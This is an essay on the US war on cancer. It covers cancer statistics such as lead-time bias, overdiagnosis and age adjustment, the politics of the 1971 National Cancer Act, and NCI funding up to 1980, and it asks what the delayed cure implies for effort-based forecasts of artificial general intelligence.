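# The War on Cancer: why a funding surge did not bring a cure on schedule, and what that means for AGI forecasts

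## Cancer, death rates and the idea of buying time with money

The war on cancer is the popular name for the United States government's campaign to find a cure for cancer by paying for much more research. It began on December 23, 1971, when President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act. The Act strengthened the National Cancer Institute (NCI), a federal institute founded in 1937, and federal spending on cancer research multiplied. Some advocates had spoken of a cure by 1976, but none came. The death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991, and the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) estimates that more than 626,000 Americans will die of cancer in 2026. Explaining why the cure did not arrive on schedule is harder than it seems, because people meant different things by a cure, and because the most quoted measure of progress can improve even if no one lives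 longer.

### What cancer is

A healthy cell divides when it receives a signal to do so, and dies when it is old or damaged. Cancer begins when changes in a cell's genes disrupt this control, as the National Cancer Institute's *What Is Cancer?* explains. Some changes leave a growth gene permanently switched on. Others disable genes that restrain growth or repair DNA, and a cell with poor DNA repair picks up further changes more quickly. Causes of these changes include copying errors during cell division, tobacco smoke, ultraviolet light and inheritance. The changes usually build up slowly, which is partly why the risk of cancer rises with age.

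A surgeon can often cut out a tumor that has stayed in one place. But cancer cells can break off, travel through the blood or the lymph system and start new tumors elsewhere. This spread, called metastasis, causes most cancer deaths.

There are more than 100 types of cancer, and even within one type, mutations can differ between patients and between cells in the same tumor. *Multidimensional tumor heterogeneity and its role in therapeutic resistance* (Mubin, Alnukhali et al., 2026) reports that across solid tumors, 30 to 60 percent of detectable mutations differ from one part of a tumor to another. This variation is a large part of why treatments stop working. A drug kills the cells that are sensitive to it, but if a few cells already carry a mutation that protects them, they survive and multiply, and the tumor grows back resistant to the drug. In colorectal cancer, doctors can sometimes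 find resistance mutations in a patient's blood months before a scan shows any growth. Some childhood tumors, though, are genetically fairly uniform.

### What would count as a cure

In public discussion, "a cure for cancer" can mean a single drug that works against every cancer. It can also mean that most patients recover, by whatever mix of surgery, radiation and drugs suits their disease, or that cancer stops being a major cause of death. A country could reach the last of these goals largely through prevention, without curing anybody. It could also cure most of its patients and still lose many people to the disease. The American Cancer Society expects about 2.1 million new cases in the United States in 2026. If doctors cured 70 percent of those patients, more than 630,000 would remain uncured.

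*Defining and modeling 'cure' in early-stage melanoma*, a review of the literature on one skin cancer, found that researchers use the word "cure" in three ways. Some mean that the disease has not come back over a long follow-up, often five years or more. Others mean that a group of patients dies no faster than the general population. A third group means that no cancer cell is left in the body. This is probably what most people imagine, but doctors can seldom verify it because surviving cells may be too few to detect.

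Patients and doctors don't always mean the same thing by "cured." In an Italian survey, *Clinicians' and Patients' Perceptions and Use of the Word "Cured"*, 73 percent of surgeons and 63 percent of oncologists defined a cured patient as one whose risk of dying of cancer is no higher than that of other people of the same age and sex. Only 30 percent of patients chose that definition, while 36 percent chose complete remission, which doctors can declare much sooner.

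By the statistical definition of cure, only some cancers were already curable decades ago. *Prognosis and cure of long‐term cancer survivors* used Italian records of more than half a million patients to estimate the share whose death rates became similar to the general population's. The share was 94 percent for testicular cancer, 75 percent for prostate cancer and 67 percent for breast cancer, but below 20 percent for cancers of the lung, liver and pancreas. Because curability differed so much by organ, the promise of a single cure by a set date was vague from the start.

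### Three measures of progress

The *Glossary* of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defines the standard measures. *Incidence* is the number of new diagnoses per 100,000 people in a given period, usually a year. The *death rate* is the number of deaths per 100,000 people over the same period. *Relative survival* is the share of patients still alive some time after diagnosis, usually five years, divided by the share expected to be alive among similar people without cancer. If 60 percent of patients are alive after five years, and 80 percent of similar people without cancer would be, relative survival is 75 percent.

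Old people get cancer far more often than young people, so an aging population pushes up the raw death rate. Statisticians therefore use the *age-adjusted death rate*, which shows what the death rate would be if the mix of ages had stayed fixed. In an invented country, cancer kills 50 of every 100,000 younger people each year and 1,000 of every 100,000 older people. If a tenth of the population is old, the raw rate is 145 per 100,000. If the risk in both groups then falls by a fifth while the old grow to a fifth of the population, the raw rate rises to 192, even though the risk is lower at every age. Adjusted to the original mix of ages, the rate falls to 116.

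In real populations too, the number of cancer deaths can rise while the risk of dying from cancer falls. Weir, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Meeting the Healthy People 2020 Objectives to Reduce Cancer Mortality*, separated the effects of population growth, aging and risk on the change in American cancer deaths between 1975 and 2009. Among white men, the yearly number of deaths grew by 45.5 percent. Population growth added 27 percentage points and aging added 40, while lower risk subtracted about 21.

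An age-adjusted death rate depends on which mix of ages the statistician holds fixed. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010), in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*, note that death rates for 2000 are 15 to 50 percent higher when the standard is the American population of 2000 rather than that of 1970. Figures from old and new reports are therefore comparable only if both use the same standard.

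### How survival can rise while deaths stay the same

Suppose that in a city of 100,000 people, 100 people a year develop a cancer that gives them symptoms. Doctors cure 40 of them, and the other 60 die three years after diagnosis. Suppose also, for simplicity, that nobody in the city dies of anything else, and that the hospital then buys a scanner.

Suppose the scanner finds the same tumors three years sooner, but early treatment works no better than late treatment. The 60 patients die on the same dates as before, but those dates are now six years after diagnosis, so all 100 patients count as five-year survivors. Or suppose the scanner finds the dangerous tumors no sooner, but also finds 100 tumors a year that would never have caused harm. Those 100 people are alive five years later, as they would have been anyway, and they raise the five-year survival rate. The table compares both cases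 with a real improvement, a drug that saves 20 more patients a year.

| | New diagnoses a year | Alive after five years | Five-year survival | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scanner | 100 | 40 | 40% | 60 |
| Same tumors, three years sooner | 100 | 100 | 100% | 60 |
| 100 harmless tumors added | 200 | 140 | 70% | 60 |
| Better drug, no scanner | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40 |

Of these changes, only the drug saves lives, but it raises measured survival the least. Statisticians call the effect of measuring survival from an earlier diagnosis *lead-time bias* and the diagnosis of harmless tumors *overdiagnosis*. Relative survival corrects for neither, because it adjusts only for deaths from other causes.

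Harmless tumors are common. Some grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first, and some stop growing or shrink. *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* (Oke, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when South Korean clinics began to offer ultrasound scans of the thyroid. Diagnoses of thyroid cancer rose fifteenfold in a decade, to more than 40,000 in 2011, and virtually all of these patients survived five years. Oke and colleagues see no evidence that anyone benefited, and many patients had surgery that they didn't need. Comparisons of survival rates between countries can mislead for the same reason. Five-year survival for thyroid cancer is 98 percent in the United States and 87 percent in the United Kingdom, yet the American death rate from the disease is slightly higher.

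Survival figures still have some value. An earlier study had found no relation, across types of cancer, between gains in survival and falls in the death rate, and many people took this to mean that the gains were artificial. Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, objected that deaths also depend on how many people get the disease. For example, the US death rate from non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, rose from 5.6 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 7.9 in 2000. But incidence rose from 11 to 20, so deaths per diagnosis fell by more than a fifth. When Maruvka and colleagues divided deaths by incidence, cancers with larger gains in survival tended to show larger falls (a correlation of −0.55 in the American data).

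Overdiagnosis could also produce that pattern, because extra harmless cases raise the number of diagnoses. So they repeated the test on cancers whose incidence had not risen, and the relation mostly held. This makes it hard to believe that the gains are mainly an illusion, but it doesn't measure how much of the gain is real. According to the American Cancer Society, five-year relative survival for all cancers together rose from 49 percent in the mid-1970s to 70 percent for diagnoses from 2015 to 2021.

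The age-adjusted death rate avoids most of the trouble because it counts deaths against the whole population, and more scanning doesn't change the size of the population. Both the American Cancer Society and Jemal and colleagues prefer it for this reason. It is the natural test of a promise to end cancer as a major killer. By that test the promise remains unmet, because cancer is still the second leading cause of death in the country, according to The ASCO Post's *ACS Report Shows 5-Year Survival for All Cancers Combined Has Reached 70%*.

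The death rate has a serious weakness as a test of research, though, because it reflects both the quality of treatment and the causes of illness, above all smoking, and responds to them only after a long delay. Jemal and colleagues attribute most of the fall in men's lung cancer deaths after 1990 to a decline in smoking that began in the 1950s. Research could therefore have been making real progress in the 1970s and 1980s even though the death rate was rising.

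### What it means to buy time with money

A *crash program* is a large, sudden increase in money and people meant to reach a goal sooner. The reasoning is that the goal takes a certain amount of research, and more money pays for more research each year. The time needed is the total research divided by the amount done each year. If a goal is 40 years away at the present level of effort, doubling the effort should cut the wait to 20.

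This can go wrong because extra money may speed up research less than the original money did. A funder who doubles a budget may have to support weaker proposals, and new laboratories may repeat what others are already doing. The *returns to effort* (how much faster research advances when yearly effort rises) are then lower than the plan assumed.

A different obstacle is the *serial step*, one that cannot start until an earlier step is finished, however much money is available. Measuring the five-year survival of patients on a new drug takes at least five years. A trial with more money can enroll more patients, but it still has to follow them for that long. If the next drug depends on the result, work on it cannot start until the result is known.

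Finally, the money may have its intended effect, but the goal may require more work than anyone estimated. It is easy to underestimate the work when nobody yet knows what the problem consists of.

These failures can look identical from the outside. The invented figures below all start from the 40-year plan, and in each failure, doubling the effort achieves the goal in 28 years instead of 20. The results differ only when effort more than doubles.

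| Years to the goal | Double effort | Four times the effort | Ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan works | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Each doubling of effort raises speed only 1.4 times | 28 | 20 | 13 |
| Serial steps take up 16 of the 40 years | 28 | 22 | 18 |
| The work required is 56 years, not 40 | 28 | 14 | 6 |

Steps that must be done one after another take at least 16 years whatever the budget, but a big enough program can still finish a larger amount of work quickly if the work can be done in parallel.

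Which of these rows describes cancer matters to forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Some of them predict how much research effort AGI will take, measured in dollars, researchers or computing power, instead of how many years. An *effort-indexed forecast* like this tends to give early dates when effort is growing fast. If yearly effort doubles every year, each new year adds about as much effort as all the earlier years combined, so a goal that would be far off at today's level of effort may be reached much sooner.

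The war on cancer is obvious evidence against this reasoning, since effort surged and the cure did not come on time. But the strength of that evidence depends on what caused the delay. If the returns to effort fell, forecasters should give less weight to each extra dollar or computer. If serial steps such as long clinical trials slowed cancer research, the case may be weak evidence about a field whose experiments finish in days or weeks. If the work required was far larger than the advocates believed, then counting effort was a reasonable method applied with a bad estimate, and anyone who does not know how much work remains could make the same mistake.

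## The promise of a cure, 1937 to 1971

President Nixon gave no date for a cancer cure in any of his main statements on cancer in 1971, although popular accounts sometimes say he promised one by 1976, the bicentennial of American independence. *The War on Cancer at 50* (KFF Health News, 2021) reports only that many people expected a cure by then. The date came from a private lobbying group, which proposed it in a 1969 newspaper advertisement, and from Congress, which adopted it unanimously in 1970.

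### A federal institute and its lobby

In 1928, Senator Matthew Neely complained that Congress had appropriated $10 million to eradicate the corn borer, an insect pest, but had never given a dollar specifically for fighting cancer (Rettig, *Cancer Crusade*, 1977). Congress created the National Cancer Institute (NCI) in 1937 and had given it a little over $2 billion in total by 1970.

Researchers and campaigners agreed that the government should pay for medical research but disagreed about how to spend the money. In 1945 a committee of medical advisers described two approaches to Vannevar Bush, who was planning the government's postwar support for science. One was a coordinated attack on a single disease, which had produced new malaria drugs during the war. The other was to let scientists study how the body and its diseases work, which had led to penicillin. The committee trusted independent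 study more. "Discovery cannot be achieved by directive," its members wrote, and they thought progress against cancer might well come from work on something else. According to Rettig, this was still the prevailing view in academic medicine thirty years later. The leaders of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that included the NCI, largely shared it.

Mary Lasker did not want to wait for discoveries of that kind. She was a former art dealer who had married a millionaire advertising executive, and Rettig credits her more than anyone else with the initiative that led to the Act. According to KFF Health News, Lasker was shocked by how little treatment had advanced when her cook fell ill with cancer in 1943. That year she went to the organization that later became the American Cancer Society and learned that it spent nothing on research. She and her friends, some of them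 in advertising, took over its fund-raising. The society raised about $356,000 in 1943 and nearly $4.3 million in 1945, of which $960,000 went to research.

Congress could provide far larger sums. Lasker's chief medical ally there was Sidney Farber, a Boston physician who had discovered in the late 1940s that antifolate drugs worked against acute childhood leukemia. In 1952 Farber argued that laboratory research had run far ahead of its use in patients because there were too few teams and facilities to test promising compounds. He and other doctors went before the appropriations committees year after year to ask for more money than the president had requested. Between fiscal years 1957 and 1967, the NIH budget grew from $213 million to $1.4 billion.

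Then the growth slowed sharply. Lasker's strongest ally in the House died, her strongest ally in the Senate retired, and federal health money began to shift from research toward medical care. The NCI had about $185 million in 1969, and Nixon asked for only $181 million for 1970, despite inflation. The institute ordered 380 monkeys killed that researchers had inoculated with human cancer material some five years earlier, though the experiment was only a year or two from useful results. The campaign for a cure therefore began partly as an effort to restore the budget, which gave its leaders a reason to make the prospects sound good.

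### How 1976 became the target

In 1968 Solomon Garb, a physician in Denver, published a book called *Cure for Cancer: A National Goal*. He argued that the United States should commit to curing cancer as it had committed to putting a man into orbit. One lesson he took from the space program was that money can buy scientific talent. Lasker gave copies of the book to her friends and invited Garb to New York. The following year she, Garb, Farber and a few others set up the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer.

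On December 9, 1969, less than five months after the first moon landing, the committee ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." Luke Quinn, Lasker's lobbyist in Washington, wrote the text, which Rettig reproduces in part. Quinn claimed that the country's top cancer researchers had no doubt that the final answer could be found, and he quoted Farber: "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Farber thought they lacked only the will and the kind of money and planning that had gone into the moon landing. Quinn also proposed a deadline: "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?"

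This was only a proposal to try. But one of the country's most prominent cancer specialists had said that a cure was close, and anyone who believed that claim had good reason to take the date seriously.

In March 1970 Representative John Rooney introduced a resolution at the request of his friend Quinn. It described the conquest of cancer as "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976" and called on Congress to appropriate whatever funds were necessary. Both chambers passed it unanimously that summer, with slight amendments. Rooney was known as one of the most feared budget cutters in Congress, so his sponsorship was a sign of how popular the cause had become.

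Also in March, Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas proposed a Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer, whose task would include recommending how to cure the major forms of cancer by 1976. He recalled that cancer researchers had once assured him that a billion dollars a year would bring an understanding of the cause and cure of cancer within a decade. This was close to an effort-indexed forecast, since it implied that about $10 billion of research would be enough.

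Rettig observes that nobody in Congress, the NCI, the American Cancer Society or the new Panel publicly called the 1976 target preposterous, and that the scientific community was silent too. He doesn't take this silence as agreement, since everyone involved could benefit from the resolution and no one was accountable for it.

### What the Panel asked for

Lasker largely chose the Panel's members, half of whom were doctors and scientists and half lay people. With Laurance Rockefeller's help, she included Republican businessmen among the lay members so that the Nixon administration would be less likely to resist the Panel's proposals. The chairman, Benno Schmidt, was the managing partner of a New York investment firm.

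The Panel reported to the Senate on December 4, 1970. It recommended moving cancer research from the NIH to a new, independent agency whose legal mission would be "the conquest of cancer at the earliest possible time." It also called for a national research plan and for raising the yearly budget from $230 million to $400 million at once, and to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976. The Panel set 1976 as the target year for spending but gave no deadline for the mission, and Schmidt told the senators that the difficulty of eliminating cancer as a major disease "must not be underestimated."

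Even the forecast that Yarborough remembered didn't support a cure by 1976. If Congress had followed the Panel's schedule, it would have spent $3 billion to $3.5 billion on cancer research from 1972 to 1976, about a third of the $10 billion.

The Panel also made a narrower claim that is easy to confuse with the bicentennial target. It estimated that five-year survival could rise from one patient in three to one in two, without any new discovery, if doctors made the best existing care widely available. With around 650,000 new cases a year, roughly 100,000 more of each year's patients would have survived five years, though about half of all patients would still have died by then. The Panel regarded early detection with prompt treatment as the most effective way to reduce cancer deaths, so lead-time bias could have accounted for part of any such rise.

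The scientific part of the report was more cautious than the recommendations. Its authors listed more than a hundred areas of promise, though a list that long can also mean that nobody knows which areas matter. They also pointed to many gaps in knowledge and a need for more basic research. Joseph Burchenal, the cancer specialist who supervised the editing, called it "a good solid report, not a brilliant report." It was finished in November, nearly two months after the Panel had settled its main recommendations, and Rettig concludes that its purpose was to lend legitimacy to a request already made.

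### Why a cure looked possible

Surgery was the main treatment in 1971. Five-year survival was 85 percent for localized breast cancer and 53 percent once it had reached nearby tissue. For lung cancer the figures were 29 and 9 percent. The Panel's scientists thought removing more tissue was unlikely to cure more people. Radiation therapy had improved greatly over twenty years, but against solid tumors that had spread through the body it mainly relieved symptoms. The age-adjusted cancer death rate rose from 112 per 100,000 people in 1930 to 130 in 1968, using an older age standard than today's. Lung cancer in men had risen dramatically, while deaths from stomach cancer had fallen.

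Patients whose disease had spread therefore had to hope for better drugs, and recent results were striking. Before chemotherapy, half of all children with acute leukemia died within about four months. By the early 1970s, according to Rettig, median survival in many clinics was three years, and some children had lived for more than five years with no sign of disease. In advanced Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system, doctors had recently begun to achieve high remission rates by combining several drugs. A combination can work where a single drug fails because cells that survive one drug may be vulnerable to another.

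People could see these dramatic changes. Robert Mayer, then a young doctor at the NCI, told KFF Health News that planes full of small children arrived every Sunday night for their monthly treatment. He said his colleagues thought the doctors "a little crazy" for giving the children cell poisons. News of the survivors spread during the 1960s.

The Panel's scientists thought cancer drugs were where drugs against infections had been in 1937, a few years before penicillin came into use. If they were right, the great successes were close. But the drugs had done best against cancers of the blood and lymph system and a few rarer tumors. Almost 90 percent of human cancers were carcinomas, which begin in the layers of cells that cover the body and line its glands. The idea that what had worked in leukemia would soon work in the lung or the colon was a guess.

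Research on viruses raised the hope of preventing cancer altogether. Scientists had found more than 110 viruses that could cause cancer in animals, as Nixon (1971) noted in his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*. Vaccines had recently brought polio under control, and Senator Jacob Javits of New York hoped to "do for cancer what the Salk vaccine did for polio." In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore, working separately, discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that some tumor viruses use to copy their genes into DNA. The discovery helped explain how an infection could permanently change a cell's genes. If viruses also caused the common human cancers, a vaccine was conceivable. But the Panel's scientists acknowledged that the search for a human cancer virus had so far produced only hypotheses.

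### The moon landing as an argument

Some of the optimism came from engineering successes. The United States had built an atomic bomb and put men on the moon, and in both cases the government had given a special organization a clear goal and a great deal of money. The Panel used these precedents to argue for an independent cancer agency. Its staff director, Robert Sweek, had managed a nuclear reactor program and wanted to run cancer research in a similar way, with a master plan and more accountability for scientists. The scientists on the Panel resisted, and the final report left the matter vague.

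Nixon adopted the comparison too. Rettig describes how members of the Panel lobbied him and his advisers during the winter of 1970. The White House also had a political motive, because Senator Edward Kennedy, a possible opponent in the 1972 election, was about to sponsor the Panel's bill. In his *State of the Union Address* (1971) on January 22, Nixon asked for an extra $100 million for "an intensive campaign to find a cure for cancer." He told Congress that the time had come for the kind of effort that had split the atom and taken man to the moon. He did not say how long it would take, and when he mentioned 1976 a moment later, he was discussing state and local government.

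A month later, in a message to Congress on health, Nixon himself wrote that most medical research differed from the space program, which had faced a technological challenge and had not needed new theoretical breakthroughs. Most medical research still needed them, he wrote, and often no amount of government money could force them. He nevertheless thought that cancer research might benefit more from a large sum of money than any other medical field. His science adviser, Edward David, told a meeting of medical colleges that results might not come for 10, 20 or even 50 years.

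### The scientists' objections

Kennedy and Javits introduced the Panel's bill in January 1971, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings on it on March 9 and 10. Much of the opposition from scientists concerned the plan to separate cancer research from the NIH. Robert Marston, the NIH director, had argued against this in a December memorandum. He agreed that cancer research deserved more money and that the Panel had identified promising areas. But virologists, immunologists and cell biologists in other parts of the NIH were studying the same basic processes, often for reasons unrelated to cancer, and he thought separation would slow everyone down.

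Marston also warned that doubling the spending in a single year would probably overload laboratories and trained staff, so the country would get less for its money than it hoped. He thought cancer research most lacked "fundamental knowledge of life processes," which central coordination could not supply. Rettig reports that many medical scientists who criticized the initiative saw no major advance close enough to justify a bigger program.

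James Shannon, who had led the NIH during its years of rapid growth, was harsher. In a letter shortly before the hearings, he predicted that an independent agency would break up the NIH, and that "uncritical zealots," publicists and empire builders would then decide which research to support. At the hearings, Senator Peter Dominick of Colorado argued that a crash program had worked for the atomic bomb and for Apollo because those were defined technological problems, whereas the necessary breakthroughs in cancer had not yet occurred.

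The supporters answered some of these objections better than others. On organization, the Panel argued that NIH leaders had to balance cancer against every other disease and would never give it priority. This was a reasonable point, but the Panel had not consulted those leaders before reaching its conclusion. Kennedy told the hearing that the case for a new agency was administrative and budgetary, and that its opponents had the burden of proof. Javits appealed to public feeling, telling the administration's witnesses that Americans felt about cancer as they had felt about the moon shot and that "we can break through here."

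Neither senator answered the complaint that basic knowledge was missing. The best reply came from Farber and Garb, who had long argued that doctors were failing to exploit leads they already had. Lasker's circle added that so many people were dying that the country could not wait for the basic science to be complete. That is a good reason to test every promising drug, but not a reason to expect a cure within five years.

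Scientific opinion was also less hostile than the fight over the NIH might suggest. David told the medical colleges that leading molecular biologists and biochemists had named cancer as the medical problem they would choose for a concentrated effort. That choice did not imply that they knew when the effort would succeed.

In May, Nixon proposed a compromise in which the cancer program would stay inside the NIH but have an independent budget and a director who answered to the president. He also warned of a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration." The Senate passed a bill by 79 to 1 in July, and the House passed its own version by 350 to 5 in November. The final Act kept the NCI within the NIH and let the president appoint the NCI's director and receive its budget directly.

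When Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on December 23, 1971, he wrote that the rate of progress in medical research "cannot be predicted with confidence" (Nixon, *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971*, 1971). In his spoken remarks, he warned against "false hopes" (Cancer History Project, *Speeches, footage, and dispatches from Dec. 23, 1971*, 2021). The following September, he still called the research "notoriously uncertain" (Nixon, *Remarks to a National Cancer Conference in Los Angeles, California*, 1972). His firm promise at the signing was about money. He told his guests that Congress was totally committed to providing whatever funds were necessary for the conquest of cancer.

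## The money, the plan and the search for cancer viruses, 1971 to 1980

For a few years, Congress came close to providing the promised money. It raised the NCI's yearly appropriation from $233 million in fiscal 1971 (the year that ended on June 30, 1971) to $815 million in fiscal 1977. That was 3.5 times as much in cash, or about 2.3 times after inflation. Inflation then reduced the institute's buying power until the early 1980s, and it did not pass its 1977 level again until 1992.

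### What the Act changed

Scientists had defeated the plan for an independent cancer agency, but the NCI still gained much of the freedom such an agency would have had. The Act required the NCI's director to send a yearly budget estimate, nicknamed the "bypass budget," straight to the president. The NIH director and the health secretary could comment on the estimate but not change it, according to the text of the law in the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Program*.

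The president and Congress could still refuse the institute's requests. For fiscal 1977 the institute asked for $948 million, the president proposed $688 million and Congress voted $815 million. The National Cancer Institute's *Comparison of the Professional Judgment Budget, President’s Budget, and Enacted Appropriations* shows that in each of the next three years Congress again gave more than the president proposed and less than the institute requested. One drawback of the new route, Rettig points out, was that no official below the White House budget office could now weigh cancer against other diseases.

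The Act also created a National Cancer Advisory Board with 23 members. The president appointed 18 of them, and up to eight could come from the general public, according to the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Advisory Board*. The NCI's director had largely controlled the old advisory council, but the new board could investigate anything the institute did. Rettig compares it to a company's board of directors.

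A smaller body, the President's Cancer Panel, turned out to matter more. Its three members monitor the program and report to the president. The panel can only advise, as Paradis, Chao and colleagues (2023) note in *The US President's Cancer Panel*, but its chairman in the 1970s, Benno Schmidt, had far more influence than that suggests. Schmidt had led the Panel of Consultants in 1970 and argued for the crash program. He had fought the creation of the new panel because his side wanted the NCI's director to have direct access to the president. As chairman, he fired the director, Carl Baker, on behalf of the advisory board, and by early May 1972 Frank Rauscher, a virologist, had replaced Baker. A former board member said in 1974 that Schmidt was the head of the program and Rauscher its "executive director."

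Other parts of the Act were meant to bring results to patients. The National Cancer Institute says the Act provided for 15 new research centers, and Congress removed the limit on their number in 1974. The centers were supposed to bring different specialists together, demonstrate the best treatment and help nearby hospitals use it. Early in 1976 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on the first 17. It found that they were too unevenly spread to put most Americans within 120 miles of one, because the institute had to choose places that were already strong in science. It also found that local doctors were not going to the centers to see the latest methods.

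The Act also revived *cancer control*, the use of existing knowledge through measures such as screening and the training of doctors. A congressional committee, quoted in the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*, complained that identifiable federal money for it had ended with fiscal 1970. Kaluzny and O'Brien explain in *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* (2020) that the law required a control program but guaranteed it no funds, so public health leaders had to lobby for them in 1973. The program's budget rose from $5 million in fiscal 1973 to $34 million in fiscal 1974.

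This program was the natural test of the Panel of Consultants' narrower claim, that wider use of the best existing care would raise five-year survival. It ran into trouble immediately because specialists disagreed about which care was best. Rettig calls this disagreement the program's basic problem. The claim depended on doctors already knowing which care was best and only needing to share that knowledge.

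### How large the surge was

The table shows the NCI's appropriations in cash and in 1971 dollars. The cash figures come from Rettig up to 1977 and from the NIH's historical budget tables after that. The conversion uses the consumer price index in the National Center for Education Statistics table *Gross domestic product price index, Consumer Price Index, education price indexes*.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation ($ million) | In 1971 dollars ($ million) | Multiple of 1971, after inflation |
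|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 233 | 233 | 1.0 |
| 1972 | 379 | 367 | 1.6 |
| 1973 | 492 | 449 | 1.9 |
| 1974 | 527 | 433 | 1.9 |
| 1975 | 692 | 521 | 2.2 |
| 1976 | 762 | 542 | 2.3 |
| 1977 | 815 | 545 | 2.3 |
| 1978 | 872 | 542 | 2.3 |
| 1979 | 937 | 523 | 2.2 |
| 1980 | 1,000 | 491 | 2.1 |

The table leaves out about $153 million for an extra quarter in 1976, when the government moved the start of its fiscal year from July to October. Official series also differ a little. For example, the National Cancer Institute's *Historical Budget Information* gives $551 million for 1974.

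Consumer prices are an imperfect guide to the cost of research, most of which is salaries and equipment. The NIH therefore uses its own index. NIH's *Biomedical Research and Development Price Index (BRDPI)* (2025) describes it as showing how much the NIH budget must change to keep the same purchasing power. For the 1970s, the choice of index makes little difference. The NCES table includes an index of university research costs, which rose 47 percent between the school years 1970–71 and 1976–77, while consumer prices rose 50 percent from 1971 to 1977. With the university index, the real increase is 2.4 times instead of 2.3.

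The choice of starting year matters more. The institute had only $181 million in fiscal 1970, and its real budget had shrunk by about 8 percent since 1963. Real spending nearly tripled from 1970 to 1977. Some of that increase came before the Act, because Nixon signed the extra $100 million for cancer research in May 1971, seven months before he signed the Act.

The Panel of Consultants had asked for $800 million to $1 billion a year by 1976. Congress gave $762 million that year, but prices had risen by almost half since the Panel reported, so the money bought only what about $520 million would have bought in 1970. Congress also appropriated less than it had authorized. Between fiscal 1972 and 1977, it set spending ceilings totaling nearly $4.4 billion and appropriated about $3.7 billion.

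Cancer funding grew partly at the expense of other fields. In the 1971 debates, people on both sides had insisted that money for cancer should not come out of the rest of medical research, and Schmidt and Rauscher later argued in Washington for the other institutes to grow too. Yet the NCI's share of NIH research money rose from 20 percent in fiscal 1971 to 35 percent in 1976. The heart institute also did well, but the remaining institutes together gained only about 1 percent after inflation. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which Rettig describes as the closest to basic biology, lost about 17 percent of its buying power.

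Those losses make it harder to say how much the effort against cancer grew. If the NIH's leaders were right that biologists elsewhere in the agency were studying the same processes as cancer researchers, that work belongs in the total. Real research spending across the NIH rose by only about a third between 1971 and 1976, much less than at the NCI. The program's supporters replied, correctly, that nobody could show the cancer money would otherwise have gone to other fields, but the growth in cancer research still overstates the growth in the knowledge it could draw on.

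### Effort before and after the surge

The NCI received $400,000 in fiscal 1938, its first year, and less than $2 million a year until 1948. Its annual funding passed $90 million in 1960. Its total funding through fiscal 1971 was roughly $2.9 billion in 1971 dollars, or 12 years of funding at the 1971 level. After fiscal 1971, it received more than that amount again by 1977.

As a simple measure of accumulated effort, the next table gives total real appropriations after fiscal 1971, including the extra quarter of 1976, divided by the 1971 budget.

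| Up to the end of fiscal | Total since fiscal 1971, in 1971 dollars | Years of work at the 1971 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $2.4 billion | 10 |
| 1980 | $4.5 billion | 19 |
| 1990 | $9.2 billion | 39 |
| 2000 | $15.3 billion | 65 |
| 2010 | $24.8 billion | 106 |
| 2020 | $34.0 billion | 146 |

The program therefore spent about ten years' worth of money, at the old rate, in the five years before the bicentennial. If the new money was as productive as the old, that would have been enough to reach a goal that was ten years away at the old pace. If the $10 billion forecast that Senator Yarborough remembered was in dollars of about 1971, the NCI did not reach that total until 1992.

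Adjusted for inflation, the budget hit its low point in 1983, about a quarter below its 1977 level. A second surge raised it by 60 percent between 1998 and 2003, to more than four times the 1971 level. It declined over the next decade and had roughly recovered by 2020. For fiscal 2026 the president proposed cutting the budget to $4.5 billion, but Congress enacted $7.35 billion. In cash that is 14 percent more than in 2020, less than inflation over the same period. Spending at about this level from 2021 to 2026 brings the accumulated total to roughly 170 years of spending at the 1971 rate.

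The later totals are probably too high, because research costs have risen faster than consumer prices. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) calculates, using the biomedical index, that its buying power was 13 percent lower in 2023 than in 2003. Adjusting for consumer prices instead would make the loss about half as large. But the totals leave out cancer research by charities, companies, other federal agencies and other countries. The NCI's planners expected the institute to account for around 70 percent of the national effort in fiscal 1978.

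### A plan with forty panels

The Act required the NCI to write a five-year version of the national plan that the Panel of Consultants had wanted. Carl Baker started on it before the law passed. According to Rettig, this was the largest planning effort in biomedical research up to then.

NCI staff began with a single goal, to reduce the number of people who get cancer, suffer from it and die of it. They divided this into seven objectives in everyday language, then into thirty-five approaches, and then into smaller elements. Over four months, about 250 scientists met in forty panels at three-day conferences and described the research projects each element would need. The results filled seven volumes. The staff condensed them into a digest and wrote a strategy around it. An operational plan followed in August 1974. It was meant to connect the strategy with the institute's actual work.

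The plan helped explain the program to Congress and gave the institute a general direction. It proposed $852 million for fiscal 1978, close to the $872 million Congress gave. But the NCI hardly used it to run its programs day to day, and Schmidt and Rauscher gave it mild support at most.

One likely reason is that the plan was a list of subjects that deserved study. Engineers planning a moon landing can work backward from the landing to each engine and valve. They know which parts must be ready before others, so they can tell when the project is late and where to send more people. The cancer panels could not say which results a cure depended on, so nobody could tell from the plan whether the program was on schedule.

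The plan's priorities also reflected the interests of the people available to do the research. Some critics argued that chemicals in the environment caused most cancers, and that the government could prevent many deaths by banning the worst of them, even without knowing how they caused cancer. The NCI's own data showed higher than expected rates of certain cancers in areas that produced industrial chemicals. The plan discussed such chemicals but gave them no special emphasis, and the institute paid them little attention until 1974. Few scientists studied them, so the research had no strong lobby, while the chemical industry had good reason to resist.

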